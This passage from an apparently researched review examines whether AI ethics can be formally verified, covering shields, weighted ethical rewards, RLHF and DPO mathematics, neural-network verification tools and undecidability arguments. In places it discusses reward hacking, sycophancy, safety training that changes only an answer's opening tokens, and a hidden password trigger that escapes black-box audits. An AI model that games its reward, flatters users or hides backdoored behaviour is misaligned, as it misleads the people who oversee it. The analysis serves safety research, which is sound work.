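The second rule has priority. When one person is drowning and another blocks the way, the robot cannot obey both rules, so only the duty to rescue binds it. The shield then removes every action that doesn't begin a rescue. Without a priority, the robot would pick one duty at random. The robot starts with no rules and learns them from a "moral judge", a person or program that tells it after a mistake what it should have done and why. If the robot walks past a drowning person, the judge's correction becomes a new rule.

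This partly answers the objection that a learner's actions cannot be explained, since each action traces back to a rule and a fact. It also produces an explicit set of rules, the kind of learned ethics that Dennis and Fisher think existing methods can verify. But Baum and colleagues report no such verification and leave all evaluation to later work. They promise only that the robot's actions will be justified by the reasons it has learned, which may be the wrong reasons.

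Dargasz's (2025) master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes the first working version. In initial tests, the robot learned its rules from feedback and followed them, although the experiments also revealed shortcomings. The thesis divides duties into constraints, such as not pushing people off the bridge, and tasks, such as rescuing someone. A shield can enforce a constraint by blocking moves, but blocking moves doesn't teach a robot how to reach a drowning person in time. Dargasz proposes training a neural network for rescues, so their success depends on learned skill that the shield doesn't guarantee.

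The thesis also considers a robot that has learned to rank rescue above the duty not to push people and pushes one person off the bridge to save another. Dargasz regards this as arguably sound moral reasoning. Many people would disagree, and proving that the robot applies its ranking correctly would not settle who is right.

### Making the ethical choice the best-rewarded one

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues kept ethics in the reward but sought a guarantee about the result. They used multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the learner receives separate rewards for its task and its ethics. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) describes their test case, the "public civility game". Rubbish blocks an agent's way to its goal, and the agent must learn to take it to a bin instead of throwing it at others.

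Suppose throwing the rubbish earns a task reward of 16 and an ethical score of −1, while walking to the bin takes longer and earns a task reward of 12 and an ethical score of 0. If the designers multiply the ethical score by a weight w and add it to the task reward, throwing the rubbish is worth 16 − w and using the bin is worth 12. At a weight of 3, the optimal policy is still to throw the rubbish, and it changes to using the bin only when the weight is above 4.

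The argument extends to any finite Markov decision process with a fixed starting point, because such a process has only finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state. Among these policies, there is a largest advantage in task reward that a less ethical policy can have over the most ethical ones, and a smallest gap in ethical score between them. If the weight on the ethical score is greater than that advantage divided by that gap, every optimal policy of this kind is one of the most ethical. Designers can therefore set the rewards so that the environment itself ensures ethical behaviour at the optimum, which is how Dargasz describes the aim.

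The guarantee applies only to the optimal policy, which a learner may not reach. With a weight of 5 in the example, binning scores 12 and throwing scores 11, so a learner within one point of the best possible reward may still be throwing rubbish at people. The best-known guarantees for learning algorithms, which Abel and colleagues cite in support of their approach, establish only that the learner will probably come within a chosen distance of the optimal reward. A designer can use a larger weight to widen the gap between the two scores, or check the finished policy directly, as with the drone.

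Baum and colleagues object to the whole approach because it assumes that moral quality is a quantity that designers can trade against parcels delivered or seconds saved. They add that an agent that acts on estimated reward cannot morally justify what it does. A model checker could still confirm that such an agent behaves as required, for example that it uses the bin.

Mathematical proofs are rare in this literature. Vishwanath and colleagues narrowed 605 search results to 62 relevant papers from before 2024, and classed only six as containing a proof. Verification was therefore rare in practice, even for learners small enough to verify. The methods are also hard to compare, because few teams tested theirs on the same problems and most compared their learner with one that had no ethics.

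### What people must supply first

All these guarantees start from information that a learner in the real world would not simply be given.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking the policy | The policy meets an obligation with a stated probability | A finite model with known probabilities and rewards, and labelled states |
| Shield | The learner takes no action that the specification rules out | A model of what each action can lead to, labelled states, and a permitted action in every state |
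| Normative supervisor | The learner takes no action that the listed norms forbid | A complete list of norms, and labels for the facts they mention |
| Weighted ethical reward | The optimal policy is as ethical as possible | A finite process, a correct ethical score, and a learner that reaches the optimum |
| Reason-based shield | The next action fits the duties that the learned rules imply | Labelled states, a sound judge, and a list of the actions that begin to fulfil each duty in each state |

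Whether a policy passes verification can depend on the probabilities in the model. In the illustration, the route with two dangerous squares met the obligation because the drone passed each one safely with probability 0.875. If the wind is slightly stronger than the designers thought and the true probability is 0.85, the chance of a safe flight is 0.85², or about 0.72, and the same policy fails to meet the obligation. The proof would still be valid, but only for the weaker wind that the designers assumed.

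A finite list of states and actions is also a simplification. Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, study households that share electricity. A household that can consume from 0 to 1,000 watt-hours, in whole units, has 1,001 possible actions. If it also decides how much to buy, it has 1,001 × 1,001, or just over a million, which the researchers consider too many to explore. They therefore use algorithms that handle continuous quantities, but a checker like the drone's cannot work with these algorithms unmodified. The cartpole's angle is also continuous. The 50,000 states in its model came from recordings of a cart that moved at random, so the model is presumably least reliable for situations that random movement seldom produces.

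Chaput and colleagues also want the learner to keep adapting after deployment, because a society's moral standards change. Each adaptation can invalidate an earlier proof. For a model like the cartpole's, checking each obligation takes half a minute, so engineers could repeat the check every night, as long as someone updates the obligations as well as the reward.

Labels are harder to obtain than computing time. On the grid, a programmer marks one square as the playground, and in the bridge simulation the state records that a person is drowning. A real drone or robot would have to recognise these things through a camera, most likely with a neural network trained on examples. Charisi and colleagues point out that learned systems are hard to certify whether the ethics is learned or only the lower-level parts that serve it. A hand-written governor that depends on such a network therefore has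 the same problem.

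## Why does training on human preferences come without a proof?

A language model produces an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the network scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement-learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action and the network is the policy.

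A language model converts its scores for possible next tokens into probabilities using the exponential function, which is never zero, so every token in the vocabulary always has some chance of coming next. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026), a mathematical review, gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Developers first train the network to predict a very large body of text, which includes threats and scams. Preference training then changes the probabilities of different answers.

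### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose a user asks for a letter that will frighten an elderly aunt into changing her will. In answer A, the model declines and offers to help with an honest letter. Answer B is the threatening letter.

In RLHF, annotators, often paid contractors, compare such answers. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict the annotators' choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the reward R. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

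P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is 1 higher and to 99.3% if it is 5 higher. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.

The annotators record only that answer A is better than answer B, not whether either is acceptable. If both answers were threats, the annotators would still have to choose one, and the milder threat would earn the higher reward. The formula also depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would not change its predictions. No particular reward therefore marks the line between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

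### The ideal result of the training

The developers next adjust the language model so that its answers earn high rewards. A model trained on reward alone could drift into odd text that happens to score well, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a single prompt, they try to maximise the average of

R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here y is an answer, π(y) is its probability under the model in training, and π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. The average is over the answers that the model in training produces. The average of the logarithm alone is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of π from π₀, which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, which Krishnamurthy compares to an elastic band.

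This problem has an exact solution:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

To get π\*, one multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(R(y)/β) and divides by Z, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. To see why nothing does better, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives R(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for R(y) turns the objective into

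β log Z − β × (the divergence of π from π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so the objective is highest there.

Suppose the starting model writes the threatening letter with probability 0.01 and declines with probability 0.99. The threat's reward is 5 lower than the reward for declining, and β is 1. If we set the reward for declining to zero, the threat's product is 0.01 × exp(−5), or about 0.0000674, and the product for declining is 0.99. Dividing the threat's product by the sum of the two gives the threat a probability of about 0.000068, or 68 in a million.

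| Reward gap | β | Threats per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the starting model) | any | 10,000 |
| 5 | 2 | 828 |
| 5 | 1 | 68 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.00002 |

The numbers fall quickly but never reach zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive, so the ideal model rarely writes the threat but still can. Drechsler and Plump make the general point that a statistical objective can strongly discourage a behaviour and still leave it some probability, whereas a formal invariant rules it out within the modelled system. The search of the oven's table ruled out having the heater on while the door is open in this way.

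In the public civility game, once the weight on ethics was large enough, every optimal policy was among the most ethical. RLHF has no such threshold, because the penalty for drifting from the starting model leaves some probability on every answer that model could give.

### What the trained model does

Real training only approximates π\*. The same parameters produce every answer to every prompt, so an algorithm cannot set one answer's probability without affecting others. The algorithm also learns from sampled answers. A model that writes the threat 68 times in a million will produce it about once in 15,000 answers to that prompt, so training will seldom encounter it and lower its probability further. Users can also type prompts that are not in the training set. The trained model's probability of writing the threat may therefore be higher or lower than the formula gives.

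Developers can also cut off rare outputs when the model is in use. One common rule keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step and gives all others a probability of zero. If every version of the threat needs a token outside the top k at some step, the model can't write it. But the rule applies to each token separately, and an improbable answer can consist of probable tokens. A letter of 14 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability of 61 in a million. Each of those tokens is among the two most likely at its step, so the model could still write the letter even if k were 2.

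The strictest rule always picks the most likely token, so each prompt has only one possible answer. The threat then has a probability of either zero or one. The developers would have to show that it is zero for every possible wording of the request, and the sampling formula doesn't help them do that.

### Could a constitution serve as the specification?

A proof about a language model would first need a specification. For the drone, the specification was a formula about a square labelled "playground". For a language model, it would have to be a formula that is definitely true or false of any conversation.

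The annotators' comparisons don't supply a property to prove. A developer could write "every answer has a reward above 3", which is formal because a computer can evaluate the reward model on any text. But a reward of 3 has no fixed meaning, because the comparisons don't determine how rewards for one prompt relate to rewards for another. A proof of this property would also show only that the language model's answers get rewards above 3 from another network, and people would still have to find out whether that reward model recognises threats.

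Some companies also describe in prose how their models should behave, as Anthropic does in its constitution and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. These documents are specifications in the everyday sense. They are useful for validation because people can read them, dispute them and notice what is missing. But a model checker cannot determine whether an answer is "honest" or "respectful" under such a document, because that requires interpretation.

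*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) discusses this problem for systems used in education, therapy and care. Someone has to translate instructions such as "be empathetic" or "avoid medical advice" into criteria that a computer can evaluate reliably. For instance, a programmer could forbid any answer that contains both a medicine's name and a number. This rule is formal and easy to check, but it would reject "The pharmacy that sells aspirin opens at 9" and accept "Stop taking whatever your doctor prescribed".

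A better rule would need to account for the situation, since the same words can support one person and harm another. Ramnauth and colleagues add that failures often build up over a conversation. A model acting as a tutor may start with suitable explanations that gradually become too advanced or repetitive, even if no single answer breaks a rule. The specification would then have to cover whole conversations.

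*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) makes a more sweeping claim about formalising what a network should do: "if we could, we probably would not need a neural network anymore." This is too strong as a general rule, because people can often state a requirement without being able to write a program that meets it. For example, engineers have stated formal requirements for networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, though those requirements concern a few physical quantities. The remark fits moral language much better, since people train models on examples of good answers partly because nobody can define a good answer.

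### An exact description that nobody can search

A language model has an exact description, because its developers have every parameter and the network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. The description omits nothing about those operations, whereas the grid used to represent the e-pucks' floor left out details of the real floor.

A language model is difficult to verify because of its size. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory about language models by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), puts the largest parameter counts in the trillions. The number of possible inputs is also a problem. An engineer could verify a trained drone by running its network once on each of 16 squares, but a language model's states are texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens, and Krishnamurthy gives about 100,000 tokens as a typical limit on the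 text a model can take into account.

A verifier can avoid running every input if the set of inputs has a symbolic description. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that proving a claim about every input is tractable only in such cases, for instance when a grammar or a logical condition defines the set. Given a list of streets, "How do I get from X Street to Y Street?" defines such a set. "Any request for help with frightening a relative" doesn't, because people can word one in endless ways and nobody has a formal rule for recognising them all.

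Abstraction could also shrink the search. Bremner and colleagues could replace distances with comparisons because their program had a variable for the distance between a person and a danger. A language model has no variable that its programmers defined as "this letter is a threat". Researchers can look for patterns of activity in the network that tend to accompany such a concept, but a proof would need a pattern that matches the concept in every case the proof covers.

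### What can verification tools prove about neural networks?

Some tools prove properties of neural networks directly from their parameters. Most of the leading ones use bound propagation, in which the tool starts with a range for each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each result. If every value in the final range satisfies the property, the network satisfies it for every input in the starting ranges.

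Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) give a small example in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes their sum and their difference, which both lie between −2 and 2, and the next layer adds these two results. A tool that handles each range separately computes a range of −4 to 4 for the total. But the total is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The tool therefore cannot confirm that the total never exceeds 3, even though this is true.

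The simple method is sound because its ranges are never too narrow, but it is not complete because they can be too wide. Better methods track how each result depends on the original inputs, which gives the exact answer here. When the ranges are still too wide, a tool can split the inputs into smaller regions and bound each separately, although the number of regions may grow exponentially.

Errors can also build up from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used the simple method for part of the calculation on small networks with 256 neurons per layer. The final bounds barely changed in a two-layer network but moved by as much as 792 in a six-layer one. They were still sound, but too loose to be useful for most purposes.

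The annual competition for these tools is a good guide to what they can verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from July 2026. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by finding a counterexample. The participants chose these problems by vote, so this high share is weak evidence about the networks that people most want verified. Some of the networks in the competition are listed below.

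| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence and its rewordings gets the right class |
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Ten properties of the advice, over ranges of five inputs |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The class of an image doesn't change if each pixel changes by at most one brightness level |
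| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The class of an image doesn't change if some or all pixels change slightly |

A language model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times as large as VGGNet-16, the largest network listed. Two of the networks are vision transformers. Language models are also transformers, but these two were deliberately tiny, with two or three layers, and classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. None of the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe generates text.

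Size is only one of the obstacles. In another experiment, Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for a network with about a billion parameters. This took nearly 27 gigabytes of memory on one processor, or half as much on each of two. But the network had a single hidden layer and the experiment measured memory use, so it is weak evidence about verifying deep networks or proving useful properties.

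The property most commonly verified in this field is local robustness, which means that a network gives the same classification to every input close to a particular example. This is worth proving for images of road signs, because a speck of dirt on a stop sign shouldn't change its classification. Local robustness is harder to apply to moral questions, where a small change of wording can rightly change the answer. For example, "How do I stop frightening my aunt?" and "How do I start frightening my aunt?" differ by one word but need different answers.

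The sentence classifier comes closest to machine ethics. The benchmark uses two of these networks. One recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, a question to which European law requires an honest answer, and the other deals with medical queries. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in several ways and used a language model to turn every version into a list of numbers. They then found the smallest box containing these lists, which had 30 dimensions in the competition. The tools had to prove that the classifier assigns every point in the box to the right class.

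Such a proof covers more than the rewordings the designers thought of, because the box contains infinitely many points. But a new rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't extend to the much larger network that produces the numbers. It also doesn't show what the chatbot will reply after the classifier recognises the question. The proposers suggest using verified classifiers as filters for larger systems, which is realistic for networks of this size.

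The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect or unsupported result for the winning tool and 94 for the tool in fourth place. They eventually want to require the tools to output proofs that other programs can check.

### High reward on average

Even with a specification and a manageable description of the model, a developer would need a way to prove that the description satisfies the specification. The developer can't infer that the model will give good answers just because training rewarded it for them. A similar inference worked for Juno, the smart-home agent, because a moral theory had to approve each action first. In RLHF, the reward model influences the parameters during training, but afterwards the language model usually answers without using it.

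Training also aims for a high average reward. Suppose a model earns a reward of 10 on 999,999 prompts and −1,000 on the remaining one. Its average is 9.999, which looks almost perfect. A high average can limit how often very bad answers occur, but this guarantee is statistical and holds only for prompts like those in the sample. Ramnauth and colleagues conclude that the guarantees from RLHF and similar training are statistical rather than formal, partly because the training data covers a tiny part of an effectively unlimited range of conversations.

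The reward is also only a proxy for what people want, and the ideal solution amplifies the reward's errors. Suppose the threatening letter opens so politely that the reward model scores it as a kind one, 5 above the refusal instead of 5 below. With β still at 1, the letter's probability rises from 0.01 to about 0.60. The training has worked as designed, but it has produced a model that usually writes the threat. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns high scores by exploiting such errors.

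The error can also come from the annotators. If they tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to favour agreement, and so does the language model. Krishnamurthy describes this sycophancy, or excessive agreement, as a by-product of preference training. A more accurate reward model would not remove it, because the reward model already predicts the annotators' preferences correctly.

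Gan and colleagues call current methods such as RLHF "empirically effective but theoretically fragile". They describe work by Qi and colleagues, who argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, enough to begin a refusal, and leaves harmful knowledge intact deeper in the network. If they are right, good results on ordinary prompts don't reliably predict what the model would write if a user got it past the opening words. The finding concerns the training methods that Qi and colleagues examined, and developers might be able to fix the weakness, but the RLHF objective does not rule it out.

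### AI feedback, direct optimisation and checkable rewards

In AI feedback, one of several newer methods that replace parts of this process, a language model does some or all of the annotators' work. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of written principles. Developers then use the results to train a preference model and adjust the language model. This lets them collect many more comparisons, and anyone can read the principles behind them, whereas annotators usually don't record their reasons.

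But the principles affect the final model only through another network's interpretation of them. If that network classifies a veiled threat as friendly advice, the error enters the training data, however clear the principle was. Developers can also train a model on the text of its constitution, or have it reason about the relevant passage before it answers. This may improve its behaviour considerably and give people a written explanation to inspect, but it doesn't turn the passage into a formula or prove that the model will apply it correctly to the next request.

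Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. It starts from the rearranged solution above, R(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. The term β log Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]))

Developers adjust the language model itself until this formula fits the recorded choices. Krishnamurthy's version of the rearranged solution has 1/β in place of β, which doesn't follow from the objective in the same review. DPO therefore has one fewer network that could fail, but its ideal solution is the same, and rare answers are still possible under it.

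It also has its own way of failing, because it depends only on the probability of A relative to B. Suppose A and B each start with a probability of 0.4, and all other answers together have 0.2. After training, A has 0.2 and B has 0.02. A is now ten times as probable as B, so the fit to the annotators' choice has improved. But A is half as probable as before, and the other answers have risen from 0.2 to 0.78. Some of them may be threats that no annotator saw. According to Gan and colleagues, Razin and colleagues proved that this effect, called likelihood displacement, can move probability to answers that mean the opposite of the preferred one.

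In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, an ordinary program computes the reward, for example by running tests on code the model has written or by comparing a numerical answer with the correct one. These tasks have a formal criterion, so the model can't exploit a learned judge's mistakes, although it may still exploit gaps in the tests. Krishnamurthy notes that the method doesn't work for subjective matters such as conversational etiquette, where no such program is available, and most moral questions have the same problem.

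Despite its name, the method verifies individual answers, not the model. During training, the program tests the code the model writes, and the model learns to pass more often. After training, the model can still write code that fails the same tests, so anyone who wants to be sure that a new answer passes has to run the tests on it.

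## Is a proof impossible, or only out of reach?

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that no general method can prove that AI systems behave as people want. They rely mainly on a theorem about computer programs that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, and on a 2017 proof that checking even simple properties of neural networks can take an enormous amount of time. Both results are correct, but they rule out less than the titles of the recent papers suggest.

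### A checker for every program

Suppose an inventor claims to have a checker that can read any program and always work out, in finite time, whether it will ever open a certain safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that would be hard for it to check. The program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. The program is safe only if the conjecture is true, so the checker would have to settle a question that mathematicians have not. Running the program for a while doesn't help, because people have already searched past 10¹⁸ without finding a counterexample.

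Another construction defeats every checker, even one that is good at mathematics. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the program's own code. The program then misbehaves if the verdict is that it behaves well, and behaves well if the verdict is that it misbehaves, so the checker is wrong either way. Alan Turing used the same idea in the 1930s to show that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

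Rice's theorem extends this to any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. "Never threatens anybody" is about behaviour, so the theorem would apply if somebody could define it formally. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines, which anyone can check.

But the theorem only rules out a procedure that is right about all programs. A program that prints "hello" and stops, for example, will clearly never open a safe. The theorem also assumes that programs can use unlimited memory. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that formal certification of alignment is impossible for open-ended inputs, but concedes that deployed language models are not Turing-complete in the strict sense Rice's theorem requires. They have a fixed context and finite numerical precision, so they cannot carry out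 every computation that a program with unlimited memory could. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and room for 100,000 of them, a model has about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible full-length inputs. No computer could ever check them all, but the list is finite, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof.

Rice's theorem applies to general-purpose programming languages such as Java and Python, which programmers have used to write ethical governors. Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues could verify their governors anyway, because they only had to check their own programs on a finite set of possible inputs. The theorem, like Fetzer's argument about physical machines, is therefore no reason to trust hand-written ethics more than learned ethics.

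### How hard is it to check one network?

Since nobody can try every input to a language model, a proof would have to use the structure of the network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Everything else in such a network is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers.

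If an engineer knows which ReLUs are active, meaning that they pass on their input, the network reduces to a linear formula. Standard methods can then quickly check whether any input violates a linear requirement, such as "the output never exceeds 3". But each ReLU can be active or inactive, so n of them have up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

Katz and colleagues showed that this problem is NP-complete. If someone claims a violation exists and lists the ReLUs that are active when it happens, a computer can check the claim quickly, but finding the right list may take far longer. A method that solved the problem quickly for every network could also be used to solve a large family of notoriously hard problems quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

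Suppose a party planner needs a guest list that satisfies a thousand conditions, such as that at least one of Anna, Ben and Carla comes. A programmer can turn this puzzle into a network. Let a, b and c be 1 if Anna, Ben and Carla come and 0 if they don't. Then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 if at least one of them comes and 0 if none does. If a condition calls for Ben to stay away, the programmer writes 1 − b in place of b. The network evaluates all the conditions and adds up the results, with some extra nodes to rule out fractional values such as a = 0.5. Its output can reach 1,000 only if some guest list satisfies every condition. A fast way to find the largest output of any network would therefore also be a fast way to solve any puzzle of this kind.

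This result is about the worst case, and a network built for practical use may be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested their tool on 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. They proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The tool could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search, so it checked far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ cases.

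Verifying hand-written programs is also much harder in the worst case than in ordinary cases. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that model checking for linear temporal logic is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard in the worst case as an NP-complete problem. The researchers who checked ETHAN's formulas used that kind of logic, and each check took less than half a minute because their model had only 54 states.

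Großmann also cites Bergsträßer and colleagues, who showed that checking even simple properties of an idealised kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete. This means that any method that is always right will sometimes need exponentially growing amounts of memory. Unlike the argument from NP-completeness, this result doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. It is a good reason to expect that no tool will ever quickly verify every transformer, but it doesn't show how hard any particular transformer is to verify.

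### A trilemma and a one-number classifier

Agarwal combines such results into a trilemma, which is that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. Tractable means that its running time grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters. Any two of the three are possible:

- Exact tools such as Reluplex are sound and complete, but can take exponential time.
- Bound propagation is sound and fast, but fails to approve some good networks.
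- A minimum score from a reward model is fast and lets through every system that scores well, but some of those systems may be bad.

Agarwal derives the trilemma from two barriers. The semantic barrier consists of Rice's theorem and the NP-completeness result. The statistical barrier is that a fast verifier can test the system on only finitely many inputs, and some good system and some bad system will give the same outputs on all of them. Agarwal claims that removing either barrier would leave the other intact.

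The paper illustrates both with a classifier that has a single parameter, θ. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, so θ must be at most 0.05. A classifier with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but a verifier can tell them apart only by trying an input between those two numbers, because their outputs are the same everywhere else.

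But the verifier has the requirement, so it can test the classifier at x = 0.05. If the output is 1, θ is below 0.05 and the classifier is aligned. If the output is 0, θ is at least 0.05, and the classifier is misaligned unless θ is exactly 0.05. By Agarwal's definition, a verifier also receives the system as input. If this means that it can read θ, it only has to compare θ with 0.05.

| Sound verifier | Aligned classifiers it rejects |
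|---|---|
| Tries x = 0.1, 0.2, … 0.9 (Agarwal's example) | All of them |
| Tries x = 0.05 | Only the one with θ = 0.05 exactly |
| Reads θ | None |

Agarwal avoids this in the lower bound on the number of wrongly rejected classifiers only by choosing the boundary after the verifier has chosen its inputs. In practice the boundary is part of the specification, which the verifier has from the start.

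The mistake matters for larger networks too. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that a computer can check linear requirements in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs. The check is sound, complete and fast, even over infinitely many inputs, because it uses the network's formula rather than a sample of its outputs. The paper also shows that the general problem for ReLU networks is in NP. If every problem in NP turned out to have a fast solution, the statistical barrier would disappear for these networks along with the semantic one. So the two barriers are not independent for a verifier that can read the parameters.

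Agarwal supports the trilemma with an experiment on a small network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs. The network should output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. Simple bound propagation proved this for a region covering 49% of the square, but was inconclusive for 64% and above. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the statistical barrier, but the experiment measures how imprecise one method is, and an exact tool could settle the question for the whole square. Each ReLU switches between active and inactive along one line in the plane of inputs, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so an exact tool would only have to examine the corners of each one.

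The statistical barrier applies to an auditor who can only send inputs to a system and read the outputs. A model could behave well until somebody types a particular password, and such an auditor would probably never type it. The trilemma also holds, at least for ReLU networks and assuming that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. Under those conditions, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast, and Agarwal doesn't need the statistical barrier to show it.

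For a developer, though, completeness is the least important of the three. A certification agency might want to approve every good system to be fair to every manufacturer, but a developer needs only the one system it releases to pass, and can choose a design that makes the proof easier.

### Building systems so that they can be verified

Melo and colleagues take this approach. They accept Rice's theorem but stress that it is about arbitrary systems. Engineers could start with a small set of components proved to be aligned and combine them only by operations that preserve alignment. They could then build an unlimited number of aligned systems without having to check each one afterwards. Melo and colleagues therefore want alignment to come from the architecture rather than from correcting a finished model.

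For example, suppose two programs have each been proved to write files only in their own folder. A program that runs one and then the other also writes only in those two folders, so the proof for the combination follows from the proofs for the parts.

Many ethical properties don't carry over in this way. Großmann cites work by Glukhov and colleagues, who showed that someone can combine individually safe answers from a model to obtain harmful information. A proof that each answer is harmless would therefore not prove that the whole conversation is. Großmann likewise argues that AI agents that each behave acceptably can produce a bad result together. Engineers can build up a proof from parts only if they first find a property that still holds when the parts are combined.

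Melo and colleagues also propose adding a filter, which works much like a shield or Arkin's governor. If a network always finishes its computation, a separate "judge" program can check each output and replace any it rejects with a harmless one, such as a refusal. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge.

The filter also needs an output to examine. A single answer from a language model always ends, because developers set a maximum length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly may never stop, so there may never be a final result to examine. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a fixed final state after a set number of steps.

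Guaranteed halting is not enough to make alignment and other properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues claim it is. Consider a program that takes an even number greater than 2, checks whether it is the sum of two primes, and misbehaves if it is not. The program stops on every input, but deciding whether it ever misbehaves would settle Goldbach's conjecture. The inputs must also be limited in size, as they are in the neural networks that Melo and colleagues use as their example, so that one can try all 2^L possible inputs of L bits. They recommend keeping such a search to about 2^80 steps, but a full-length input to the language model described earlier has about 1.6 million bits, which gives roughly 2^1,600,000 possibilities.

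Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that restricting AI to finite machines doesn't solve the problem. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can decide, for every statement of a standard logical language, whether it is true in all finite structures. No procedure can therefore settle in general whether safety requirements hold on all possible finite systems. He accepts that a requirement can in principle be checked on a single finite system, which is the case that matters to a developer releasing one model.

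Gumbau Mezquita argues that an advanced AI might keep rewriting itself, so a proof about its current version would not cover later ones. He claims to show that no procedure can predict whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change, but his example doesn't support this. In it, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and each change leaves a program that answers at most one input. No safe program stays safe, so a procedure that always predicts that a safe program will become unsafe is always right.

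The claim does hold for some other kinds of change. Suppose a program is safe if it answers question 0, and the next version answers question 0 only if the present version answers question 1. Predicting whether a safe program stays safe then means determining whether it will ever answer question 1, and Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program. But developers don't have to predict anything if they can produce the new version and check it before running it. For a finite system this is possible in principle, and the main obstacle is then the amount of computation each check takes.

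### Rulebooks for programs that a model writes

Language models also write programs and submit them to be run. The model is finite, but it can write in a language that puts no fixed limit on memory or running time, so Turing's and Rice's results become relevant again. Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that reads each program and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper has one set of rules for approving programs and another for rejecting them, and it must base every decision on evidence that a computer can check in finite time.

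Pérez-Acle proves that for each of three simple rules, no pair of rulebooks can cover every program correctly.

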